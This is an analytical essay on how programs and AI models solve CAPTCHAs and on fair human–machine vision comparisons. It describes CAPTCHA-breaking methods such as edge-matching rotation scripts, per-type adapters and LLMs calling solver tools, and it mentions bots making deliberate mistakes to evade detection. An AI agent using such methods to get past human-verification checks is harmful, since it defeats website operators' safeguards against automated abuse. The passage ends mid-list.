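Developers train a program to solve CAPTCHAs by showing it thousands or millions of images with the right answers and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match. The program can use anything the images have in common, including patterns that no person would notice. To find out whether it has learned rules that work only on CAPTCHAs from one generator, researchers have to change the puzzle in a way that would hardly trouble a person, then see whether the program still solves it.

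### Finding characters and recognising them

A text CAPTCHA sets two problems: where each character is, and which character it is. In 2004, Chellapilla and Simard, in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, tackled them separately on six CAPTCHAs. For each one they wrote a routine by hand to locate the characters, then trained a neural network, a program that consists of many simple connected units, to recognise them. If s is the chance of locating all the characters, r the chance of recognising one of them and n their number, the chance of solving the puzzle is

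s · rⁿ.

On the CAPTCHA used by the email service Mailblocks, the program located all the characters in 88.8% of challenges and recognized 95.9% of the characters it located. With seven characters per challenge, that gives a success rate of 66.2%. On Google's CAPTCHA, the program recognized 89.3% of the characters it located, but it located all of them in only 10.2% of challenges, so it solved 4.9%. If it had located every character in every challenge, it would have solved about 48%.

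The hand-written routines relied on incidental facts about each website's images. The lines Ticketmaster drew across its letters were thinner than the letters, so the routine deleted everything thin. People can read the letters without knowing this. Chellapilla and Simard expected that a new font, distortion or style of arc would require extensive work from an attacker. Some of the work did carry over, since a slightly adjusted version of the Ticketmaster routine helped solve 45.7% of the puzzles in Yahoo's new CAPTCHA. But the researchers had noticed the similarity and made the adjustment themselves.

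Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005), in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, then compared programs with people on the second problem alone. Each character appeared in its own box, so it did not have to be located first. In seven experiments, 44 employees of a large software company and a neural network identified characters under increasing distortion or clutter. The network matched or beat the people in all seven. Its lead was large when the distortion rippled the strokes themselves. At the third of four levels of rippling, it recognised more than 99.5% of characters, while people did poorly.

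However, the network trained in each experiment on 90,000 characters with the same kinds of distortion as the test, all in Times New Roman, and the paper describes no comparable training for the participants. The experiments show that a program can match or beat people at naming isolated characters from a known generator. They don't cover separating characters that touch or overlap, a task at which Chellapilla and Simard had called humans "far better than computers". Both papers advised designers to make that part of the puzzle harder.

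### A network that reads the whole word

That advice held for less than a decade. The 99.8% accuracy that Google publicised in 2014 came from Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their network needs no separate routine to locate the characters. It takes in the whole image and estimates the probability of each possible length and of each possible character in each position. The probability of a particular word is then

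P(word | image) = P(length | image) × P(first character | image) × P(second character | image) × …

and the program outputs the most probable word. In their worked example, which uses a photograph of the house number 175, the network gives a probability of 0.9 to a length of three and 0.9 to each of the right digits. The whole number therefore gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and no other candidate comes close. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the early layers of the network separate the characters and the later ones recognise them, although nobody programmed this division of labour.

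The network trained on millions of reCAPTCHA images and scored 99.8% on 100,000 others from the same source. Its design limits it to eight characters, so it can't transcribe a nine-letter word, however clearly printed.

The training method is much more general than the network it produces. Goodfellow and colleagues had first developed it to read house numbers in street photographs. It transcribed 96% of the numbers in a public collection correctly, and Google used it to transcribe close to 100 million numbers around the world. But house numbers and CAPTCHAs each had their own network, with a somewhat different structure, and each network needed its own very large set of labelled training images. Goodfellow and colleagues report no attempt to read house numbers with the CAPTCHA network.

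### Vicarious and the recursive cortical network

Vicarious, a Californian start-up, made a much larger claim in 2013. It announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs from major websites up to 90% of the time, using something like the brain's own method. The company called this the first time that anyone had achieved "this distinctively human act of perception". Its co-founder Dileep George argued that CAPTCHAs contain the main difficulties of visual perception in miniature, so the company had needed to understand how the brain solves them in order to solve them in a general way. He told Scientific American, in *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, that the company was working on a general vision algorithm and that "CAPTCHA is a stepping stone to that."

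Other researchers were doubtful, mainly because Vicarious had released a video and not a paper. Nils Nilsson of Stanford, who had taught George as a doctoral student, thought the software was probably a good advance but wanted to know more. Yann LeCun of New York University said that other groups with brain-inspired vision systems had published their results on standard benchmarks, which allowed comparison. Over the previous decade, von Ahn had heard as many as 50 claims to have beaten CAPTCHAs, and he found it hard to tell how much better this one was. George replied that writing papers could be constraining, and his co-founder D. Scott Phoenix said that they didn't want to give spammers ideas. The researchers' objection was a good one, because Vicarious had made a claim about how its software reached a high score, and a video of solved CAPTCHAs is evidence only of the score.

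The paper that critics had asked for appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2017, according to Live Science's *Robot cracks captchas in minutes*. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* describes the system, which George and his colleagues call a recursive cortical network. The network builds a model of each letter from examples. The model records which parts of the picture are the letter's contours, its interior and the background, as George explained in WGBH's *AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say* (2017). Short pieces of contour combine into longer ones and then whole letters. To read a CAPTCHA, the program searches for the set of letters that best accounts for the whole image. If one letter covers part of another, the program can treat the missing edge as hidden, whereas a simpler method might mistake it for a different shape.

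The published scores were lower than the announced 90%. Inside Science reported that the system was 66.6% accurate on reCAPTCHA and more than 50% accurate on a variety of text CAPTCHAs. The announced and published figures aren't strictly comparable, because the websites may have changed their puzzles between the two.

A standard neural network needed a training set 50,000 times as large as the system's, according to a passage from the paper quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2017). At that ratio, the system would need 20 labelled images where the network needed a million. On a benchmark of text in ordinary scenes, the system also outperformed neural networks, with a training set one three-hundredth the size. It needed less data partly because its designers had built in assumptions, such as the separation of an object's outline from its surface. George compared these to a scaffold that evolution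 has put in the brain. Building in assumptions is a reasonable way to reduce the data needed, but it means the comparison is between a system that starts with knowledge about shapes and one that has to learn nearly all of it from examples.

The researchers also moved the letters slightly further apart, which doesn't hinder a human reader and may even help. The standard network, which had been highly accurate at the original spacing, failed on the new spacing, while the researchers' recursive cortical network did not. The standard network had evidently learned to read letters only at the distances in its training images. The recursive cortical network had something closer to a model of each letter that it could use wherever the letter appeared. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) describes a similar result with kinds of visual noise that neither system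 had been trained on, where the standard network's performance fell significantly more. Vicarious, the company behind the recursive cortical network, chose both of these changes itself, and they are small. They support the claim that its system coped better with altered text, but not that it could see in general.

This work did not lead to general vision. Three years after the *Science* paper, George and colleagues still presented the network as a case study on the way to general intelligence and wrote that AI was "not close to human intelligence" in its flexibility. They also warned against treating the ability to solve a particular task very well as a sign of intelligence, a warning that applies to their own company's 2013 announcement. The models that now handle unfamiliar images are mostly large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and Vicarious had offered an alternative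 to that approach. The company had never promised quick results, since Phoenix had not expected full AI before 2028. But its success with CAPTCHAs was a poor guide to which approach would lead to broader vision.

### Shortcut learning

The standard network's failure on wider spacing is an example of shortcut learning, a term Robert Geirhos and colleagues used in their 2020 article *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on the test distribution because some cue happens to accompany them there. It fails when the cue no longer accompanies the right answer. If a shortcut and the rule the designers intended both give the right answers on the training examples, training doesn't favour the intended rule.

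Suppose half the photographs in a CAPTCHA show a bus, and a large patch of yellow appears in 95% of the bus photographs but only 5% of the others. A program that answers "bus" whenever it finds yellow is right 95% of the time. The website then replaces its bus photographs with ones from a city where the buses are red, and only 5% of the new ones contain a yellow patch. The program now recognises 5% of the buses and still rejects 95% of the other photographs, so its accuracy drops to 50%, no better than tossing a coin. People would find the new puzzle as easy as the old one.

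Testing on more photographs from the first city would never have exposed the problem. New test images can show that a program has memorised its training set, but not that it relies on a cue found in both the training and test sets. To detect that kind of shortcut, someone has to change the cue while keeping the task the same, as the Vicarious team did with the spacing.

Not every narrow solver relies on a shortcut. A program might recognise buses by their shape, in any colour and from any angle, and still be unable to recognise anything else. It would handle new pictures of buses but fail on other kinds of object.

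### Thirteen kinds of object

The program Plesner and colleagues used to beat reCAPTCHA's image grids is limited in this sense. They started with YOLOv8, a ready-made network for recognising objects in images, and trained it further on about 14,000 labelled CAPTCHA photographs. It could recognise only 13 classes of object, which was enough because Google's puzzles used no others.

Despite its 100% success rate, the program's first choice was right only 82.4% of the time when it had to assign a photograph to one of the 13 classes. If a grid required nine correct labels and the errors were independent, the program would pass only about 17% of grids (0.824⁹). The puzzle is easier than that because a visitor who has to find hydrants needs to know only which photographs contain one, so it doesn't matter if the program labels a bus as a car. The program also clicks any photograph for which it gives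 the requested class a probability above 20%, even if another class scores higher.

For the puzzles that divide one photograph into squares, the program used a version of the network that covered only nine of the 13 classes, with stairs among those missing. It skipped any puzzle that asked for a missing class. The 100% therefore means that the program always passed eventually, not that it answered every puzzle correctly. Under the most favourable conditions in the study, it went through 2.7 puzzles on average before passing, and sometimes as many as eight. This isn't an unfair advantage, because people may also see several puzzles before reCAPTCHA accepts them. But passing without being able to find stairs doesn't show much about vision, even within the 13 classes. Plesner and colleagues report no test on photographs from other sources or with the usual backgrounds changed, so it is unclear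 how far the program also relied on shortcuts.

### A rotation puzzle solved without recognition

Fehrensen and Hubler (2026), of Bern University of Applied Sciences, showed in *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* that some visual CAPTCHAs don't require recognising objects. They collected puzzles from darknet websites, whose visitors often switch off JavaScript, the programming language that lets a website follow a visitor's mouse. Without JavaScript, a website can't add most behavioural checks to its puzzle, so passing depends almost entirely on the image.

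In one type of puzzle, the website cuts a disc out of the middle of a picture and turns it by a multiple of 45 degrees, and the visitor has to turn it back. A person might look for a horizon or a face and set it straight. The researchers' script instead measures how the brightness changes along the edge of the disc and along the edge of the surrounding ring, then finds the angle at which the two sets of measurements match best. It solved ten out of ten puzzles, at 0.006 seconds each. Ten is a small sample, since a script that solved only 74% of such puzzles would still get ten out of ten about one time in 20.

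Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, a news report from September 2026, says the rotation script also uses circle-detection mathematics from the 1970s, but the paper uses that method for a different puzzle, in which the visitor has to click the only incomplete circle among many. A second script detects edges in the image, works out which circles they could belong to and checks each circle for a gap. It also solved ten out of ten puzzles, in 1.4 seconds each.

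Since the rotation script only compares edges, it should work just as well on a meaningless pattern, as long as lines continue across the cut. If the website covered a wide band around the cut, the script would probably fail, though a person could still turn a face the right way up. Neither script could solve the third puzzle in the study, which asks for the squares that contain insects. The insects appear in photographs, pixel art and stylised drawings, so the solver has to recognise them. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all ten of those puzzles.

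General-purpose models did worse on the rotation puzzle. Gemini solved at most seven out of ten. Grok 4.20 and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved one each, about what random guessing among the eight angles would achieve. When Fehrensen and Hubler showed the models all eight possible positions and asked them to pick one, GPT-4o solved five and Grok six or seven. Both could often recognise a correct alignment even though they couldn't work out the angle.

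The researchers then let the models call the rotation script. GPT-4o and Grok submitted its answers and went from solving one out of ten to solving all ten, although their vision had not changed. Gemini received the same correct answers but rejected some and solved eight. In one case the disc fitted best at about 129 degrees, but the website accepted only multiples of 45, so the script correctly proposed 135. Gemini chose 315 degrees, which turned the disc upside down.

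Fehrensen and Hubler attribute the rejections to the small misalignment, because Gemini accepted every proposal when they gave it the exact angle. The misalignment explains why Gemini rejected the answer, but not why it preferred one that was wrong by 180 degrees. All the proposals in the second trial were right, so accepting them doesn't show that Gemini could have detected a wrong one.

### One model with twenty adapters

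A single system that passes many kinds of CAPTCHA may be a collection of specialists rather than one program with general vision. *MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 20 CAPTCHA types with more than 180,000 training examples, about 9,000 per type on average, and 4,000 test puzzles. All 20 solvers share one small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers left its weights unchanged and trained a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each type. The software uses a label on each puzzle to select the adapter, so the system doesn't have to identify the CAPTCHA type itself.

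The adapters helped a lot on some puzzle types and very little on others. The figures below are the shares of puzzles the model solved within two attempts.

| CAPTCHA type | Without an adapter | With its own adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted word | 2.0% | 98.5% |
| Clicking letters in order | 34.0% | 92.5% |
| Hollow pattern | 94.0% | 99.5% |
| Sliding block | 10.0% | 36.5% |
| Classic characters | 2.5% | 32.5% |
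| Swapping jigsaw pieces | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The distorted words and the classic characters are both text CAPTCHAs, and the model could read almost none of either at first. After training on each type separately, it read nearly all of the words but only a third of the character strings, perhaps partly because the letters of a word help to predict one another. Reading distorted text is evidently not a single skill that a system either has or lacks. The jigsaw result shows that training on a puzzle type doesn't guarantee success, at least for a model of this size.

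Wu and colleagues don't report testing any adapter on a CAPTCHA type other than its own, which would have been the most direct way to find out what the adapters had learned. We therefore can't tell whether the adapter for distorted words would help with classic characters, or still work if the distortion changed.

On the same benchmark, three larger general-purpose models solved between 92% and 96% of the distorted words within two attempts, without an adapter or any training on it. The small model reached a similar score only after specialised training on thousands of such puzzles, so the scores alone don't show which system was trained this way.

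A program can pass the same challenge by matching edges, using a shortcut or actually recognizing what's in the image, so a narrow solver's success shows at most that it scores as well as humans. But the limits of narrow solvers aren't evidence that machines in general lack broader vision. The rotation script can't find an insect because nobody built it to, but Gemini can.

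## Comparing human and machine scores and errors

Showing that a program matches people on a CAPTCHA requires measuring people too. The human baseline is the score people get on the same test under stated conditions. Searles and colleagues measured this baseline for CAPTCHAs in everyday use. After surveying popular websites, they paid 1,400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to solve ten CAPTCHAs each. They compared the results with figures that other researchers had published for bots.

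### Human pass rates

| CAPTCHA | People, seconds | People, accuracy | Bots, seconds | Bots, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA tickbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | no figure | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose rotation and selection | 18–42 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

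Searles and colleagues take these figures to suggest that bots can beat people on both speed and accuracy for all these types. Schneier (2023) repeated the result without the qualifier "can" in *Bots Are Better than Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs*. The figures support a weaker claim, because they include no bot result for the Arkose puzzles and the bot's 17.5 seconds on reCAPTCHA's images falls within the human range.

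For distorted text, the human "accuracy" figures measure agreement as a stand-in for accuracy. The researchers showed each image to three people and checked whether at least two typed the same thing. Agreement was 84% for simple text, 62% for moving text and 50% for masked text, but it rose to 93%, 90% and 73% when the researchers ignored capitalization. Agreement can be higher than accuracy. If three people each read 75% of images correctly and never make the same mistake, at least two of them will agree on 84%.

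The tickbox row lists accuracies of 85% on the easy setting and 71% on the hard one, which are also the percentages of participants who saw only the tickbox. The row probably records how often Google asked for nothing more, not how often people managed to tick the box.

If bots really do solve 98% of hCaptcha's image puzzles and people 71%, a pass is weak evidence that the visitor is a bot. With equal numbers of bots and people, 58% of those who pass a single puzzle would be bots (0.98 / (0.98 + 0.71)). Requiring several correct answers helps a website when people are better than bots, but here it would favor the bots. Requiring five in a row would admit 90% of bots and 18% of people. The website could instead reject visitors who do too well, but then a bot would only have to make a few mistakes on purpose.

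The comparison is limited as evidence about vision. The bot figures come from separate studies with their own puzzles, so nobody tested people and programs on the same images. For distorted text, the bot's speed and accuracy come from two different papers.

The human figures also depend on circumstances. Participants originally earned $0.30 for ten CAPTCHAs, or $0.75 if they also had to fill in ten account forms, and the researchers doubled both sums afterwards. Those with forms to fill in took 26.7% longer over the CAPTCHAs on average. In a follow-up on dropout, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end. The baseline therefore describes people who were willing to continue and who took as much care as they thought the pay deserved. We can't tell whether a participant who missed a traffic light failed to see it or didn't care much about getting it right.

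### Conditions for a fair comparison

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) separates competence, the underlying knowledge or ability, from performance, what someone does on a given test. It uses the example of infants, whose performance, as psychologists have long known, can understate their competence. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They know something about gravity but lack the motor control to show it in how they handle toys.

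A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone argues that we should be equally careful before concluding that a machine can or can't see something.

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) offers a checklist with the same purpose. It includes aligning the conditions for people and machines and testing whether a result holds when the images change. For visual puzzles, the conditions to align include viewing time, instructions, practice and answer format.

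Whether people outscore models can depend on how long people look at the picture. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people and 20 vision-language models 960 questions about pictures, drawn from ten benchmarks. When people saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they answered 66.9% correctly, and 13 of the models scored higher. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they answered 81.0% correctly, and only six of the same models scored higher.

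Readers of most benchmark reports cannot check for this. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 of them and found that 52 gave no human score. Only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

Display size matters too, particularly for small details. V*, a benchmark of questions about small things in large pictures, has a published human score of 98.95%. The participants in *HumanVQA* reached only 60.6% on a sample of its questions, even with unlimited time. They couldn't zoom in, and some of the targets may have been too small to make out on their screens. Beating them on such a question shows that a model received more detail, but not that it sees better.

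Instructions and presentation can instead put machines at a disadvantage. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), researchers first showed models the pictures they had drawn for people, with speech bubbles and lines to mark where someone was looking. Two of the models named the marked object only 37.5% and 43.8% of the time. When the researchers moved those cues into text and marked the picture only with a green box round the object, models recognised the objects reliably, and GPT-4o named every one. The results from the original pictures alone would have suggested that the models couldn't recognise ordinary objects.

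Practice is harder to equalise, because people have a lifetime of seeing and a network usually has only its training set. Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a drawing contained a closed outline among other, open lines. It was right 99.95% of the time. People were right 88.4% of the time on a slightly different task, choosing between two drawings. When the researchers changed the drawings without retraining the network, it still did well with curved outlines, but its accuracy fell to about chance when the lines changed colour or varied in width. People scored 90.5% when the lines were white instead of black.

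A further experiment showed that a program can do well on this task without following an outline all the way round. Funke and colleagues trained a second network that could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels from drawings of 256 by 256. It scored close to 90%, mostly by looking for the loose end of a short line, which in those drawings indicated an open outline. The original network evidently didn't depend on this clue, since it did well on drawings where the second one failed. Funke and colleagues therefore don't claim to know how the original network worked, or even that it had no concept of a closed shape. But its score of 99.95% was no evidence that it would do as well as people on a slightly different drawing.

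Answer format affects scores. Kang and colleagues gave people and models two options per question. When they restored the original two to five options for 192 of the questions, accuracy fell by 16–21 points for people and 18–26 points for models. Format can also make answers look stranger than they are. Some networks, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, label a pattern of grey bars "crossword puzzle". In an experiment Firestone describes, people who had to choose from a few of the same labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

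Testing people and machines on identical images isn't always fair. In one set of experiments that Firestone discusses, people could recognise an object from a small crop of a photograph until the crop shrank past a critical size, when their accuracy collapsed. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same crops. But the experimenters had found those crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues found crops by testing a network, its accuracy collapsed just as suddenly, so the sharp threshold was not unique to people, although the network relied on different parts of the picture.

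Other differences have survived this kind of scrutiny, at least for a while. Firestone gives the example of puzzles that involve judging whether two abstract shapes are the same. Nine networks of the type then standard for images performed at or near chance, and neither eyesight nor the answer format could explain their failure. One proposed explanation was their lack of feedback connections, which carry signals from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Funke and colleagues studied the same family of puzzles and concluded that feedback might not be necessary. Even in a fair test, the failure of nine networks doesn't show that other networks would fail.

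### Comparing the errors

Error consistency measures how far two observers succeed and fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, took the measure from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between people. The observed agreement is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

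p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and error consistency is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If a person and a program each solve 90 of 100 puzzles, the agreement expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and κ depends on how many puzzles both miss.

| Puzzles both miss | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (identical errors) | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
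| 1 (as chance predicts) | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0 (wholly separate errors) | 0.80 | −0.11 |

The formula works badly for most CAPTCHA results because it needs errors from both the person and the program. A program that never fails has a κ of exactly 0 with any person who sometimes fails, whatever method the program uses. Unequal scores also limit κ. If a bot solves 98% of puzzles and a person solves 71%, κ can't exceed about 0.10, even if the person misses every puzzle the bot misses. The estimate is also unstable when there are few errors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) gives methods for calculating the margin of error and planning large enough experiments.

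Geirhos and colleagues therefore used images that were hard for both people and machines, such as line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They compared people with 16 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the combined pictures, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was also 0.07 between people and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, but 0.71 between CORnet-S and ResNet-50.

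The researchers concluded that people and these networks very probably used different strategies, because they held that two observers with the same strategy must make similar errors. This is reasonable only if both observers receive the same information. In *HumanVQA*, all five people who could take their time answered one question correctly, but only one of the six who had just a glimpse did, even though both groups almost certainly had the same kind of vision.

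The mixed pictures came from earlier work on texture and shape. If a picture shows a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, people say "cat", while many networks of that period said "elephant". Researchers summarise such answers as a shape bias, for which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the formula:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

A network that names the shape in 20 pictures, the texture in 60 and something else in 20 has a shape bias of 20/80, or 25%. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), people choose the shape about 95% of the time, while ResNet-50 typically classifies by texture on 70–80% of trials.

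This looked like a basic difference between human and machine vision, but it came partly from the training and partly from the test pictures. Firestone reports that networks learned to go by shape once researchers had repainted the training pictures so that texture no longer indicated the right answer. In the test pictures, the texture covered the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams* found that removing it from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict* adds that the "texture" often contains recognisable outlines of the object it came from, so an answer counted as texture may rest on shape.

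Other studies used model metamers, which are images that produce the same activity at some stage of a network although they may look quite different to people. Researchers make them by adjusting one image until it produces the same activity at that stage as a photograph does. Jenelle Feather and colleagues reported in 2023 that people often couldn't recognise images matched at the late stages of a network. The network was insensitive to differences that people notice, which its accuracy and errors on ordinary photographs would not have revealed.

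### Do newer models see more as people do?

Those findings all concern networks that only sorted images into categories. Vision-language models also learn from text, which seems to make them rely more on shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that these models tend to use shape by default, but a prompt can steer them towards texture with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the bias isn't a fixed property of how a model sees. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape in image networks guided by language during training.

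Their errors also have something in common with ours. In *HumanVQA*, the model that best matched the majority answer of a group of people had a κ of about 0.4. A single person matched the majority of the others at 0.63 when everyone had read the question first and could take their time. The 0.4 is not evidence of a rise from the 0.07 of 2020, because the pictures and questions were different and a majority answer is less erratic than one person's. But the errors of the stronger models overlapped with those of unhurried viewers more than accuracy alone would predict. This was true even of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which got 93.5% of the questions right, more than people did in any viewing condition.

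Visual search gives a similarly mixed result. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) asked 1,250 people and several models to look for a target among other items. People and models both found the target easily when it had a unique colour. When only a combination of features, such as colour and orientation, set it apart, both did worse as the number of items grew. Human and machine error rates correlated at 0.82, so the same displays tended to be hard for both.

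When there was no target, people took extra time to make sure. In the difficult searches, models strongly favoured one answer, "present" or "absent", whatever the display contained. Zhang and colleagues infer that the underlying computations differ significantly. They may well be right, but a habit of answering "present" when unsure could also come from how a model chooses its answer rather than how it sees.

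Machines now describe whole scenes nearly as well as people do. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 with people on 100 film stills of complicated social situations. Descriptions by models that predate large multimodal systems were worse than the lowest-ranked human descriptions. Those by newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the highest-ranked human ones. The newer models did about as well on 100 unpublished pictures that couldn't have been in their training data.

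The remaining difference was that models' descriptions sometimes depended on different parts of the picture than people's did. Murlidaran and Eckstein tested this by covering a third of each picture at a time and measuring how much the description changed. The measure is rough because it uses only three regions per picture, and of all the errors in the study, this one affected the quality of descriptions least.

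Models behave less like people with symbols such as letters and chemical notation. People recognise these symbols easily and find reasoning about them harder, but *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026) found that models frequently do better at the reasoning than at the recognition. The paper's explanation is that models often rely on what they expect to see. If so, a correct answer to a difficult question about a picture isn't good evidence that a model has read the picture correctly, though it usually would be for a person.

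### Telling agents apart by how they answer

If programs can match human answers, a website might still catch them by watching how they reach those answers. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) call this a "Process Turing Test" in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*. They gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the tasks came from cognitive psychology, but they included two kinds of image-grid CAPTCHA.

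The researchers found no significant difference between the CAPTCHA scores of people and agents (p = 0.77), but measures of how each participant clicked reliably separated the two groups. These measures were how far the participant worked through the squares in sequence, how often they changed direction and how many squares they selected unnecessarily.

Agents matched human scores on 13 of the 30 tasks. For each task, Rmus and colleagues trained a classifier to tell people from agents and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen agent as more likely to be a machine than a randomly chosen person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the 13 matched tasks, its average AUC was 0.55 when it used only the scores and 0.88 when it used data on how the participants had worked. Training on human behaviour made other models harder to detect, but much of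 this benefit disappeared when the task changed.

Three of the four authors have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Rmus, Hardy and Mayank Agrawal list Proof of Human, PBC, as their affiliation, and the fourth, Thomas Griffiths, is at Princeton University. Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, a summary of the work for a general audience, says the three are building Proof of Human, a system that verifies website visitors without showing them a puzzle. This is no reason to dismiss the data, but independent researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

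The matching CAPTCHA scores also depend on the set-up. One of the two CAPTCHAs used grids in which one object stretches across several squares. In Roundtable's trial on Google's reCAPTCHA, the same three models almost never solved grids of this kind.

The order of clicks is also weak evidence about vision. A person has to move a hand from square to square, so clicking neighbouring squares in turn saves effort. The agents received a screenshot and returned a position, and separate software did the clicking. An agent therefore has no reason to follow that order, even if it recognised the buses exactly as a person would. Unnecessary selections are more relevant, since they may reflect a mistake about what a square contains.

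None of this matters to a website as long as the method catches bots. But a difference in process shows only that machines and people see differently, not that machines see worse. People also differ from one another, as the κ of 0.33 between them on the mixed pictures shows, and we don't conclude that one of them must see badly. If a model answers more questions correctly than people do, under conditions that are fair to both, and keeps doing so when the pictures change, it would be odd to mark it down for looking at a different part of the image.

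If a machine uses a different method from people, that is a reason to test it more widely. Someone who knows how people see can guess fairly well which changes to a picture will trouble them, but that knowledge is a poor guide to a system that works differently. The network that could find closed outlines in black, for example, could not find them in white. To learn whether an unfamiliar method is also fragile, we have to try it on pictures and puzzles that its makers didn't prepare it for.

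## General-purpose models on unfamiliar CAPTCHAs

Developers train a narrow solver on the CAPTCHA it is meant to beat, so a pass mainly shows that the training worked. A general-purpose model that passes without such training must be using abilities it already had. Each additional type of CAPTCHA it passes with the same weights makes it less likely that the model relies on a trick specific to one CAPTCHA generator.

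*Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025), by Teoh, Lin and colleagues, describes Halligan, a solver that uses a vision-language model. For every visual CAPTCHA, Halligan turns the instruction into a goal and the puzzle into a set of possible answers, then searches for the answer that best meets the goal. In a rotation puzzle, the possible answers would be the angles and the goal would be an upright object. Halligan solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges from 26 types of CAPTCHA. The researchers also ran it for 30 days inside services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, where it solved an average of 70.6% of live challenges that were new to it.

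A narrow solver could have attempted only a few of the 26 CAPTCHA types, so Halligan's scores are better evidence of broad visual ability than a narrow solver's 100%, even though they are lower. But the scores reflect both the model and the method it was given. Teoh and colleagues designed the prompts and decided to treat every puzzle as a search, so the model didn't have to work out how to approach an unfamiliar task, whereas a person does.

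### What counts as untrained

Halligan's live challenges were new in the sense that its designers hadn't adapted it to them, but the underlying model may have trained on many similar ones. Screenshots of image grids, guides to solving them and collections of labelled puzzles have been on the web for years, and companies train vision-language models on enormous amounts of web material. These companies seldom publish a full list of their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether it included a particular CAPTCHA.

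The same doubt applies to benchmarks. *COGNITION* took its main set of puzzles from Open CaptchaWorld, a collection made public in May 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5, the best model in the study, that August. GPT-5 could therefore have trained on the collection, though the dates alone don't show that it did.

A model can also get relevant practice without seeing any CAPTCHAs. Companies train agents to click, drag and type on ordinary web pages, which presumably helps with slider puzzles. This practice doesn't weaken the evidence much, because people bring similar experience to their first slider. Training on thousands of solved sliders would weaken it, because the model would then be comparable to a narrow solver on those puzzles.

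Researchers can rule out memorised answers by generating new images, but the models may still have been trained on the same type of puzzle. A better safeguard is to invent a new type after the models are released. This works only once, because developers may train the next generation of models on the puzzles after they become public. A higher score could then reflect either better vision or familiarity with the puzzles.

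When a CAPTCHA may have been in a model's training data, failures are easier to interpret than successes, because leaked answers can raise a model's score but are unlikely to lower it. Such a failure counts at least as much as one on a new CAPTCHA.

### Old types and new types

*COGNITION* tested seven set-ups of models from 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 378 puzzles of 18 types. Each model received the picture and the instruction and typed its answer, giving a pair of coordinates if the puzzle called for a click. On average, the set-ups solved 42.3% of the puzzles on the first attempt with the original instructions and 43.4% with prompts rewritten for each type. GPT-5 did best, with 59.4% and 60.7%.

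These averages conceal a split. On 11 of the types, mostly ones that involve recognising or matching pictures, the average was above 40% with both kinds of prompt. On six others it stayed below 20%:

- clicking icons in a given order
- marking the end of a path
- picking the largest of several regions
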